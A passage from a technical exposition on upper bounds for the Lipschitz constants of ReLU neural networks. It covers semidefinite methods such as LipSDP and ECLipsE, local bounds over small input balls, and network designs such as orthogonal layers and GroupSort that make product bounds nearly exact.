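For |x|, the first weight matrix is the column (1, −1). With Λ = λI,

M_1 = λI − (λ²/4) W_1 W_1ᵀ.

The matrix has eigenvalues λ along (1, 1) and λ − λ²/2 along (1, −1), which are both positive when λ is between 0 and 2. The output weights (1, 1) have length √2 and lie along the first direction, so the bound is √(2/λ). It is 1.414 at λ = 1 and 1.026 at λ = 1.9, and it approaches 1 as λ approaches 2. The bound is valid for every λ between 0 and 2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is its exact value.

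The four-neuron network with alternating output weights has incoming weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and outgoing weights (−1, 1, −1, 1). M_1 has eigenvalue λ − λ² along (1, 1, 1, 1) and λ in every perpendicular direction, so λ must be below 1. The outgoing weights have length 2 and are perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1), so the bound is 2/√λ, which approaches 2 as λ approaches 1. This improves on the product bound of 4, but it is the same for any biases. When the four biases are equal, the function is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0.

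Both results are instances of a formula for networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output. Let p_i be the weight into neuron i times the weight out of it, and rescale so that every incoming weight is 1 or −1. With a separate λ_i for each neuron, the square of the bound is

p_1²/λ_1 + ... + p_n²/λ_n + (p_1 + ... + p_n)² / (4 − λ_1 − ... − λ_n).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest possible bound is half of |p_1| + ... + |p_n| + |p_1 + ... + p_n|. This equals M, the larger of the sum of the positive p_i and the sum of the absolute values of the negative p_i. For these networks, the method removes all the slack that comes from the weights but none from the biases.

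With more inputs, the best matrix bound can be above M. The max-cut network of a triangle, ReLU(p − r) + ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(r − q), has a true constant of √2 ≈ 1.414. By symmetry, the best Λ has the form λI, where λ must stay below 4/3, and the bound approaches 1.5 as λ approaches 4/3. For every network built from a graph this way, the square of the best bound equals the standard semidefinite relaxation of max-cut. Goemans and Williamson proved in 1995 that this relaxation overestimates the largest cut by less than 14 percent, so the Lipschitz bound is less than 7 percent above the true constant.

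The table compares the methods. The fourth column uses the best Λ at every layer, and the fifth is the average over matrix products.

| Network | True constant | M | Best matrix bound | Average over products | Best rescaling | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.24 | 4 | 4.47 |
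| Four neurons, equal biases | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Triangle | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| diag(2, 1), then diag(1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| diag(2, 1), diag(1, 1), diag(1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 |

### Choosing the multipliers: LipSDP and ECLipsE

In a real network, software has to find the matrices Λ. LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), chooses them all at once. It combines the inequalities for all the layers into one large matrix and requires that this matrix have no positive eigenvalues. Minimising the bound under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find.

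Of LipSDP's three variants, LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, so Λ = λI, and LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. Rescaling a neuron can loosen the LipSDP-Layer bound. For example, if we multiply one neuron's incoming weight in the |x| network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the best single λ gives a bound of 5.05, while separate multipliers still give 1.

The third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds a constraint for every pair of neurons and is not valid. For neurons i and j with pre-activation changes v_i and v_j and output changes r_i and r_j, it assumes that

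(r_i − r_j)² ≤ (r_i − r_j)(v_i − v_j).

Suppose one neuron's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 and the other's from −1 to 0. Both pre-activations change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the version with all the pair variables nearly matched a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The two valid variants have fewer variables and give larger values, so this result doesn't show that they are accurate.

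*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the large problem into layers. It proves that LipSDP's large matrix is positive definite exactly when every M_k is and the last one satisfies a condition involving the output weights, so splitting the problem does not loosen the bound. The algorithm computes the M_k in order, solving a small semidefinite program at each layer for the Λ that minimises the largest eigenvalue of W_(k+1) M_k⁻¹ W_(k+1)ᵀ.

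Looking only one layer ahead can loosen the bound. For the matrices diag(2, 1), diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 2), any M_1 = diag(1/4, m) with m between 1/4 and 1 solves the first program and gives the same result at layer 2. But the final bound is 2 if m = 1 and 4 if m = 1/4, because layer 3 stretches the second coordinate. LipSDP optimises both hidden layers together and reaches 2.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) generalises the matrix condition to any run of consecutive layers, which suits bounds between two hidden feature maps. It also accepts separate slope limits for each neuron, which helps when the inputs stay within a small region. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a full set of constraints that holds only for the ReLU and its mirror image, whereas LipSDP's inequality holds for every activation with slopes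 between 0 and 1. A version of these constraints for differences between two inputs could give smaller Lipschitz bounds than LipSDP.

### Formulas without an optimiser

ECLipsE-Fast, the second algorithm of Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces each small program with a formula. It sets Λ = λI with

λ = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of W_k M_(k-1)⁻¹ W_kᵀ),

which makes the smallest eigenvalue of M_k as large as possible. The result never exceeds the product bound, but the formula ignores the next weight matrix. For |x| it picks λ = 1 and returns 1.414, and for the three diagonal matrices it returns 3.35.

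*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu) multiplies this λ by a number c between 0 and 2. In the |x| example, letting c approach 2 makes the bound exact. The best c depends on the network, so Syed and Hu propose trying several values and keeping the smallest bound. They also give formulas with a separate multiplier for each neuron. One divides by the sum of the absolute values in each row of W_k M_(k-1)⁻¹ W_kᵀ, which is faster to compute than a largest eigenvalue.

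On four MNIST classifiers from Xu and Sivaranjani, the best formula improved on ECLipsE-Fast by 3 to 8 percent. With 100 neurons per layer, the bound fell from 18.79 to 17.32. The row-sum formula was the worst of the five on the three wider networks but the best on random networks, where it lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64 for 100 layers of 100 neurons each. Setting c = 1.3 lowered the bound on the MNIST networks but raised it on the random ones, so it is worth computing several formulas, which takes little extra computation.

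### Accuracy and computing time

Kuang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement comes from rescaling alone. They trained a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and 10 outputs to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST, then computed three bounds.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | |
| Best rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

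A standard optimiser searched for the best rescaling by adjusting the logarithms of the 200 neuron scales, starting from no rescaling. It achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. This network's true Lipschitz constant is unknown, so the table doesn't show how far 17.88 is above it. The comparison covers one network, and ECLipsE's time depends on the solver and its tolerance, here a strict 10⁻⁹. The paper also reports that the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds nearly disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

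All three bounds in the table are within a factor of 1.5 of one another. The network is shallow, so the product bound accumulates slack over only a few layers. The choice of method matters more in deeper networks.

Depth is also where LipSDP becomes expensive. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give these costs, up to constant factors:

| Method | Cost | Effect of doubling depth | Effect of doubling width |
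|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | n⁴m⁴ | 16 times | 16 times |
| ECLipsE | nm⁴ | 2 times | 16 times |
| ECLipsE-Fast | nm³ | 2 times | 8 times |

In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron did not finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer did not finish within that limit at 50 layers. Both ECLipsE algorithms stayed close to the corresponding LipSDP values wherever a comparison was possible. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks and exceeded a 30-minute limit on 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds on 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

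*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews another method, EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an optimisation over eigenvalues and keeps its optimal bound. ECLipsE uses less memory, because the number of matrices it stores at a time does not grow with the network's depth.

### Biases and the limits of fast methods

Better multipliers cannot remove the slack that comes from ignoring the biases, and even fast methods that include the biases have limited accuracy. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network to within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard, even if the network has only one input. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time upper bound therefore exceeds the true constant by nearly 5 percent or more on some networks. The networks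 used in the proof get deeper as the logic problem they encode gets larger.

An exact or nearly exact answer may thus need a search whose time can grow exponentially. According to Kuang and colleagues, *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce some of the slack from effects such as dead neurons and biases.

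Splitting into cases, as LipMIP does, can also tighten a matrix bound. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the best matrix bound is 2 over the whole line but 1 on each side of 0, and 1 is the true Lipschitz constant.

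## Nearby inputs: bounds that hold in a small region

The global Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, including pairs that are far apart or don't resemble real data. A robustness guarantee for one image only concerns inputs near that image, so a local constant is enough. Local bounds can be much smaller than global ones because the steepest part of the network may lie outside the region, and because many neurons may stay on or stay off throughout it, which leaves fewer activation patterns to consider. Whether a neuron stays on depends on its bias, so local bounds also use the biases, which do not appear in the matrix-valued global bounds.

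### Deleting neurons that stay off

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a product bound of 2 over the whole line, twice its true Lipschitz constant. On the ball of radius 1 around x = 3, which is the interval from 2 to 4, x is always positive, so the first neuron is always on and the second always outputs 0. Deleting the second neuron's row from W_1 and its column from W_2 changes nothing on this interval. Each matrix is then the single number 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exact.

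The bound stays at 1 for any radius up to 3. A larger ball contains inputs on both sides of 0, so each neuron is active on part of the ball and inactive on the rest, and the bound returns to 2.

The range of a deeper neuron depends on the layers before it, so the general procedure starts at the input and works forward. Let c be the centre of the ball and R its radius.

1. Run the network on c and record every pre-activation.
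2. Bound each neuron in the first layer. If its pre-activation at c is z and its row of weights is w, its pre-activation stays between z − R‖w‖ and z + R‖w‖ in the ball. The extremes occur a distance R from c, along −w and w.
3. A neuron is settled if this whole range has one sign. Delete the row of each neuron that is settled off, and the matching column of the next weight matrix.
4. Compute the spectral norm t_1 of the reduced first matrix. The features of every input in the ball lie within t_1 R of h_1(c).
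5. Repeat from step 2 at the next layer, with h_1(c) as the centre and t_1 R as the radius.

The feature distance at layer k between any two inputs in the ball is then at most t_1 t_2 ... t_k times the input distance. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so this bound never exceeds the global product bound.

Avant and Morgansen refine this procedure for neurons that aren't settled by keeping one of the two inputs fixed at c. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −1 at c and at most 1 elsewhere in the ball. Its pre-activation can rise from its value at c by at most 2, which raises its output by 1. Measured from c, its output therefore changes by at most half as much as its pre-activation, so they multiply its row by 1/2. This is enough to certify the prediction at c, because the guarantee compares every perturbed input with c, but it doesn't bound the feature distance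 between two perturbed inputs. If the neuron's pre-activations at those inputs are 0 and 1, its outputs also differ by 1.

They tried an early version on AlexNet in 2020. The 2021 version also covers max pooling, and they applied it to AlexNet and VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers. The local bounds in their examples were smaller than the global ones.

### Merging layers that stay linear

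Deleting the neurons that stay off throughout the ball makes no use of those that stay on. If all the remaining neurons in a layer stay on, the layer is affine in the ball, and we can multiply its weight matrix by the next one before taking the norm.

In the earlier example network, W_1 has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), W_2 is the row (3, −1), and all biases are zero. Its global product bound is 21.2 and its true Lipschitz constant is 9.

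| Centre | Radius | Layer-1 neurons | Bound with deletion | Bound with deletion and merging | True local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.5 | on, off | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | on, on | 21.2 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | neither settled | 21.2 | 21.2 | 9 |

In the first row, deletion leaves the numbers 3 and 3, whose product equals the true constant. In the second row, nothing can be deleted, and only merging the two matrices shows that they stretch different directions. The ball in the third row includes inputs where the second neuron is off, so the true constant rises to 9, but the bound rises much more.

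Merging can also remove slack that is unavoidable in bounds based on the weights alone. The network with four hidden neurons, equal biases of 1 and alternating output weights computes a constant function, but every such bound is at least 2. Within radius 1 of x = 3, all four neurons are on, so the product W_2 W_1 is −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

### Why the advantage fades

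As the ball grows, fewer neurons are settled as always active or always inactive, because each neuron's range widens in proportion to the radius. Once no neuron is settled, the procedure returns the global product bound.

Depth has the same effect, since the radius passed to each layer includes the slack from all earlier bounds. Suppose every layer has norm 2, the initial radius is 0.01, and deletion doesn't reduce any of the norms. The radius is 0.64 after six layers and 1.28 after seven. A neuron with a weight row of length 1 and a pre-activation of 1 at the centre is settled if the incoming radius is below 1, so such neurons are settled in the seventh layer but not in the eighth. Halving the initial radius keeps them settled for only one more layer.

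Part of this growth is avoidable. In the example network around (2, 1), the output neuron's pre-activation is 5 at the centre. Passing on a single radius gives the pre-activation a range of 5 ± 21.2R, which is enough to prove that the neuron stays on when R is below 0.236. The actual range is 5 ± 7.07R while both hidden neurons are on, so the output neuron stays on up to a radius of 0.707.

### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

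A different approach bounds each entry of the Jacobian over the ball. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) starts from a range for each neuron's input, which determines whether the neuron's slope is fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or could be anywhere in between. It then works backwards from the output, computing lower and upper limits for every entry of the matrix product.

On the interval from −1 to 1, each neuron in |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is active for some inputs and inactive for others. The derivative is a_1 − a_2, where the slopes a_1 and a_2 each lie between 0 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. This gives the exact bound of 1, whereas deletion alone gives 2. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, bounding the slopes in this way gives 2, twice the true constant, because it treats the two slopes as independent.

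Errors in the limits build up with depth. Fast-Lip, an earlier method that computed the limits one layer at a time, gave useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac reduces the build-up by using the limits from layers it has already processed. If the sign of the product multiplying an unsettled slope is known, that sign determines whether a slope of 0 or 1 gives the largest entry. RecurJac fixes the slope at that value and merges the neuron into the neighbouring weight matrix, which leaves the same problem for a shallower network. For a network with L layers, RecurJac takes at most L times as long as Fast-Lip, and Zhang and colleagues report local bounds up to two orders of magnitude smaller.

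Turning entrywise limits into a Euclidean bound still loses information. Taking the largest absolute value of each entry discards the signs, and this can raise the spectral norm.

### Local matrix bounds: ECLipsE-Gen-Local

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines the settled neurons with the matrices M_k that limit the feature difference separately in each direction. The range of neuron i in layer k is its pre-activation at the centre, plus or minus R times the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of

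W_k M_(k-1)⁻¹ W_kᵀ.

In the first layer, M_0 is the identity, so this entry is ‖w‖² and the range is the same as in step 2. In deeper layers, the range accounts for which directions the earlier layers stretch, so it can be narrower than one based on a single radius.

The ranges then sharpen the inequality behind M_k. If a neuron's slope lies between α_i and β_i, its pre-activation change v_i and output change r_i satisfy

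(r_i − α_i v_i)(r_i − β_i v_i) ≤ 0.

An unsettled ReLU has slopes 0 and 1, which gives the global inequality r_i² ≤ r_i v_i. A neuron that is settled off has r_i = 0, and one that is settled on has r_i = v_i. When a whole layer is settled, the algorithm merges it with the next one.

The method has three variants. Acc solves a small semidefinite program at each layer with one multiplier per neuron, Fast uses one multiplier per layer, and CF replaces the program with a formula. Narrower slope ranges never loosen the bound if the multipliers for all layers are jointly optimal. The method doesn't have this guarantee because it chooses multipliers one layer at a time, accounting only for the next layer.

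#### Random ReLU networks

The paper tests the methods on 20 random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs, using a ball of radius 1. The table compares four of the methods.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron, global | Acc, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 2.57 | 0.447 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 10 | 12,360 | 4.94 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 40 | 5,187 | 3.19 | 0.170 |
| 25 | 60 | 106,596 | 7.95 | 0.002 |

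Acc gives a smaller value than LipSDP-Neuron for 9 of the 20 networks and a larger value for the other 11, so the paper's full results don't support its description of Acc as at least as tight. In those 11 cases, choosing multipliers one layer at a time probably loosens the bound more than the local information tightens it. A global bound is also valid in any ball, so it makes sense to compute both where the network is small enough and keep the smaller one.

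#### Shrinking the ball

A second experiment varies the radius for leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0. The table gives the Acc bounds.

| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
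| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Global product bound | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

At the smallest radius, all three bounds match the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. No valid bound can be smaller than that norm, so the bounds are exact up to rounding. The closed-form variant is much looser, still giving 600,000 for the 30-layer network at a radius of 1/3125.

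In the deep networks, the bound falls suddenly as the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, by a factor of about 10 million with 30 layers and by 16 orders of magnitude with 60. This is probably because a smaller bound at one layer narrows the ranges at the next, which settles more neurons and lowers the next bound too. A loose bound early on has the opposite effect. The paper's 20 larger random networks, which have 30 to 70 layers and use ELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also split into two groups at a fixed radius of 1, with Acc giving less than 0.01 for 12 of them and more than 50 for the other 8.

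### Choosing the ball for a certificate

A local bound holds only inside its ball, so the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius. The margin certificate is therefore the smaller of R and m / (√2 L), where L is the local bound for the output scores on a ball of radius R and m is again the margin at the centre. A large ball makes L large, and a small ball limits the certificate to R, so an intermediate R gives the largest certificate.

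*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* gives local bounds from the Fast variant for an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. The table uses these bounds around one test image, with an assumed margin of 2.

| R | L | m / (√2 L) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| 1/16 | 74.4 | 0.0190 | 0.0190 |
| 1/32 | 58.1 | 0.0243 | 0.0243 |
| 1/64 | 44.6 | 0.0317 | 0.0156 |

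Analysing the ball of radius 1/32 gives the largest certificate. Local information barely changes the bound for this network until the radius falls below 1/8. At 1/8, L is still 78.6. For a second MNIST classifier, whose training penalised large Jacobians, the paper tries eight radii per image. The average certified radius is 6.14 times the one from the global product bound of 236.

### Inside one affine region

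If no neuron switches between active and inactive within the ball, the ball lies inside a single affine region. The local constant is then exactly the spectral norm of one matrix, that region's Jacobian.

The largest ball around c inside the region has a radius equal to the smallest distance from c to a boundary where a neuron switches. Within the region, each pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so if its value at c is z and its gradient is g, its boundary is |z|/‖g‖ away from c. In the example network around (2, 1), the distances are 6/3 = 2 and 13/6.40 = 2.03 for the hidden neurons and 5/7.07 = 0.707 for the output neuron. The bound of 7.07 is therefore exact for any ball around (2, 1) with a radius of up to 0.707.

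In a large network this radius is usually tiny, because a single neuron close to switching limits it. If the distances to the switching boundaries of 10,000 neurons were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest boundary would be about 0.0001 away.

A ball that crosses a boundary contains other Jacobians, and the local constant is the largest norm among them. The Jacobian at the centre then gives only a lower bound. The network

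y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(1 − 1000y)

shows how misleading that can be, since its only steep part is the interval from 0 to 0.000001. The local constant on a ball around x = 1 is 0 up to a radius of 0.999999 and a million for any larger radius.

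## Networks designed to make the product bound nearly exact

A designer can choose the layers, activations and training so that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is close to the network's true constant, instead of sharpening the bound for a given network. The usual design makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product bound is then at most 1, and multiplying the output by L gives a bound of L. The hard part is bringing the true constant close to the bound, because a network with a bound of 1 and a true constant of 0.05 can fit very little.

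### Linear layers

Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a network without activations whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity, the product bound is exact only if every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. Their proof also shows how much an ill-conditioned layer loosens the bound. The inverse of any factor W_j is a product of the other factors in a suitable order, so the other norms multiply to at least ‖W_j⁻¹‖. The product of all the norms is therefore at least ‖W_j‖ ‖W_j⁻¹‖, the condition number of W_j. If one layer has singular values 10 and 0.1, the bound is at least 100, even though the whole network computes the identity.

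Training can remove this waste because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, W_1 = diag(a, 1) and W_2 = diag(1/a, 1) multiply to the identity for every positive a, and the product of their norms is the larger of a and 1/a. If a starts at 100, training that penalises the bound pushes a towards 1 and lowers the bound from 100 towards 1 without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues conclude that in networks with spare parameters the product bound becomes tight when training penalises it. Their theorem identifies the weights that minimise the bound, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds them, and it covers only linear networks. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, no choice of weights brings the product bound for the function |x| below 2.

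### Orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm, is the way to make a layer 1-Lipschitz that takes the least computation. It sets the largest singular value to 1, but the others can be much smaller. For example, normalising the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) gives singular values 1 and 0.333. If random rotations separate ten such layers, the root-mean-square stretch of a difference vector is 0.053, although the product bound is 1. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that the signal shrinks in the forward pass and the gradient shrinks in the backward pass, which makes training harder.

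An orthogonal matrix does not shrink vectors in any direction, since all its singular values are 1. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) groups methods for training orthogonal layers by where they impose the orthogonality constraint.

- A penalty on the squared entries of WᵀW − I pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality. It competes with the rest of the training objective, so it doesn't strictly guarantee a norm of at most 1.
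- A formula turns unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The Cayley transform, for instance, takes any square matrix θ, sets A = θ − θᵀ and returns (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the result is a rotation by 90 degrees.
- The optimiser moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the weights never leave it.

Another formula of the second kind repeats the step

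W ← W (I + ½ (I − WᵀW)),

which changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 1 stays where it is, and 0.333 becomes 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.999.

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers avoid the repeated steps by dividing each column of a parameter matrix P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of PᵀP. The resulting matrix always has norm at most 1, and its columns have length 1 if those of P are perpendicular. Columns that aren't perpendicular to the others come out shorter, which limits the range of the layer's outputs, so training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular.

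### The objection to ReLU

Orthogonal weights deal with misalignment, but a ReLU still discards the part of a difference that reaches an inactive neuron. Because of this loss, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, a ReLU network with one output and weight matrices of norm at most 1 must be affine if its gradient has length 1 at almost every input.

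The proof works backward from the output. Let w be the row of output weights and D the activation pattern of the last hidden layer. The gradient can have length 1 only if ‖w‖ = ‖wD‖ = 1, so w is zero at every inactive neuron. Since this must hold at almost every input, each neuron with a nonzero output weight is active almost everywhere. Its ReLU therefore has no effect, and the last two weight matrices merge into one with norm at most 1. Repeating the argument removes the other ReLUs one layer at a time. The theorem requires the equality condition for the product bound to hold at almost every input, whereas the bound is exact if the condition holds in just one region.

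The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so no such network computes it. The same restriction affects robustness certificates. For a two-class classifier with a 1-Lipschitz score, the absolute value of the score is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate is smaller than this distance wherever the gradient norm is below 1. The theorem implies that a ReLU network with norm-constrained layers can have exact certificates at every input only if its decision boundary is flat.

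Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and an overall Lipschitz bound of 10. The largest Jacobian norm they observed for the ReLU network was closer to 8 than to 10. A tightness ratio of about 0.8 is very high compared with ordinary trained networks, but it came with a loss of nonlinearity. In the most constrained networks, about 10% of the neurons were active on every training image, so their ReLUs had no effect on the training data. In a network trained without the constraint, almost no neuron was active on more than 40% of the images.

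### Sorting activations

Anil and colleagues propose replacing the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it maps each pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). In each region where the order doesn't change, the activation only permutes its inputs, so it preserves all lengths. Because the activation is also continuous, its Lipschitz constant is 1 by the same segment argument as for ReLU networks.

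MaxMin computes |x| with no slack at all. Take

W_1 = the column (1, −1)/√2, W_2 = the row (1, −1)/√2.

The sorted pair is (|x|, −|x|)/√2, so the output is |x|. Both norms are 1, so the product bound is also 1. The ReLU version of this network has half the slope because one neuron is always off, whereas sorting reorders the values and keeps both. MaxMin applied to (x, 0) gives (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)), which is the ReLU output plus the part that ReLU discards.

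If all weight matrices are square and orthogonal, every layer of a GroupSort network preserves the distance between any two inputs in the same region. The network therefore attains the product bound throughout the input space, which no ReLU network can do.

To measure how much the extra slope helps, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to separate two distributions of points and scored each network by the difference between its average outputs on the two. They chose the distributions so that the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone with slope 1 and scores exactly 1. In the table, FullSort sorts the whole layer as one group.

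| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A similar test, with real MNIST digits against the output of an image generator, shows the effects of the weights and the activation separately. Higher scores are better, but the best possible score is unknown. With spectral normalisation, the ReLU network scored 0.95 and the MaxMin network 1.36. With orthonormal weights, they scored 1.40 and 2.16.

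### Residual layers that account for the ReLU

ReLUs can also keep the full slope if each layer's constant comes from a better argument than multiplying norms. A convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

Let d be the difference between two inputs and r the resulting change in the ReLU outputs. The inner-product property of the ReLU gives ‖r‖² ≤ r · Wd, so the squared output distance is

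‖d − τ Wᵀr‖² = ‖d‖² − 2τ r · Wd + τ² ‖Wᵀr‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − τ (2 − τ‖W‖²) ‖r‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz. The triangle inequality alone would give 1 + τ‖W‖², which can be as large as 3. With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|, so the product bound over such layers is exact for |x|.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that networks built from these layers can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise affine function with one output. These networks can therefore approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded set.

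### Plain ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz map

The theorem about |x| rules out exact representation, but plain ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers can get arbitrarily close. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) proves this for any map f, with any number of inputs and outputs, that is 1-Lipschitz on a closed and bounded set. For every ε > 0, some ReLU network whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 stays within ε of f on that set. A computer has checked every step of the proof in the Lean language.

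#### The absolute value by small rotations

A network of width 2 shows the main idea. It takes an input x between −B and B and starts from the point (x, 0). It then applies J steps, each of which rotates the point anticlockwise by 180/J degrees and replaces its second coordinate t by ReLU(t). The output is minus the final first coordinate.

A positive x rotates half a turn through the upper half-plane to (−x, 0). Its second coordinate is never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the output is exactly x. A negative x starts on the left half of the horizontal axis. Each rotation takes it below the axis and the ReLU projects it back onto the axis, which multiplies its distance from the origin by cos(180°/J). After J rotations, the output is |x| cos^J(180°/J).

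| Steps J | Slope for positive x | Slope for negative x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.605 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.952 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.995 |

The first coordinate also has to pass through a ReLU. Adding B before the ReLU and subtracting it in the next layer leaves the coordinate unchanged, because it is never below −B. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with J hidden layers and a product bound of 1.

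In the shallow network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the neuron that switches off carries the whole difference between two inputs. In the rotating network it carries only a small fraction, sin θ, where θ is the rotation angle in radians. Each layer therefore loses a fraction of about θ²/2 of the length. With θ = π/J, the total loss over J layers is about π²/(2J), which goes to zero as J grows.

#### The general proof

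For a general map f, Goujon first reduces the problem to finitely many sample points x_i, chosen so that every input in the set is within ε/3 of one of them. If a 1-Lipschitz network is within ε/3 of f at every sample, it is within ε of f everywhere in the set, because neither the network nor f can change by more than ε/3 between an input and the nearest sample.

The network then has to move each sample from (x_i, 0) to (0, y_i), where y_i = f(x_i). Like the ReLU, the building blocks are firmly nonexpansive, so the difference Δ between two samples before a step and the difference Δ' after it must satisfy ‖Δ'‖² ≤ Δ' · Δ. A direct move from (x_i, 0) to (0, y_i) makes Δ' perpendicular to Δ, which violates the inequality unless Δ' = 0 and the samples merge. Goujon therefore splits the quarter turn into J small turns and multiplies the positions by the cosine of the angle at each one. Together,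 the J turns scale the positions by cos(90°/J) to the power J, which is 0.988 for J = 100 and approaches 1 as J grows.

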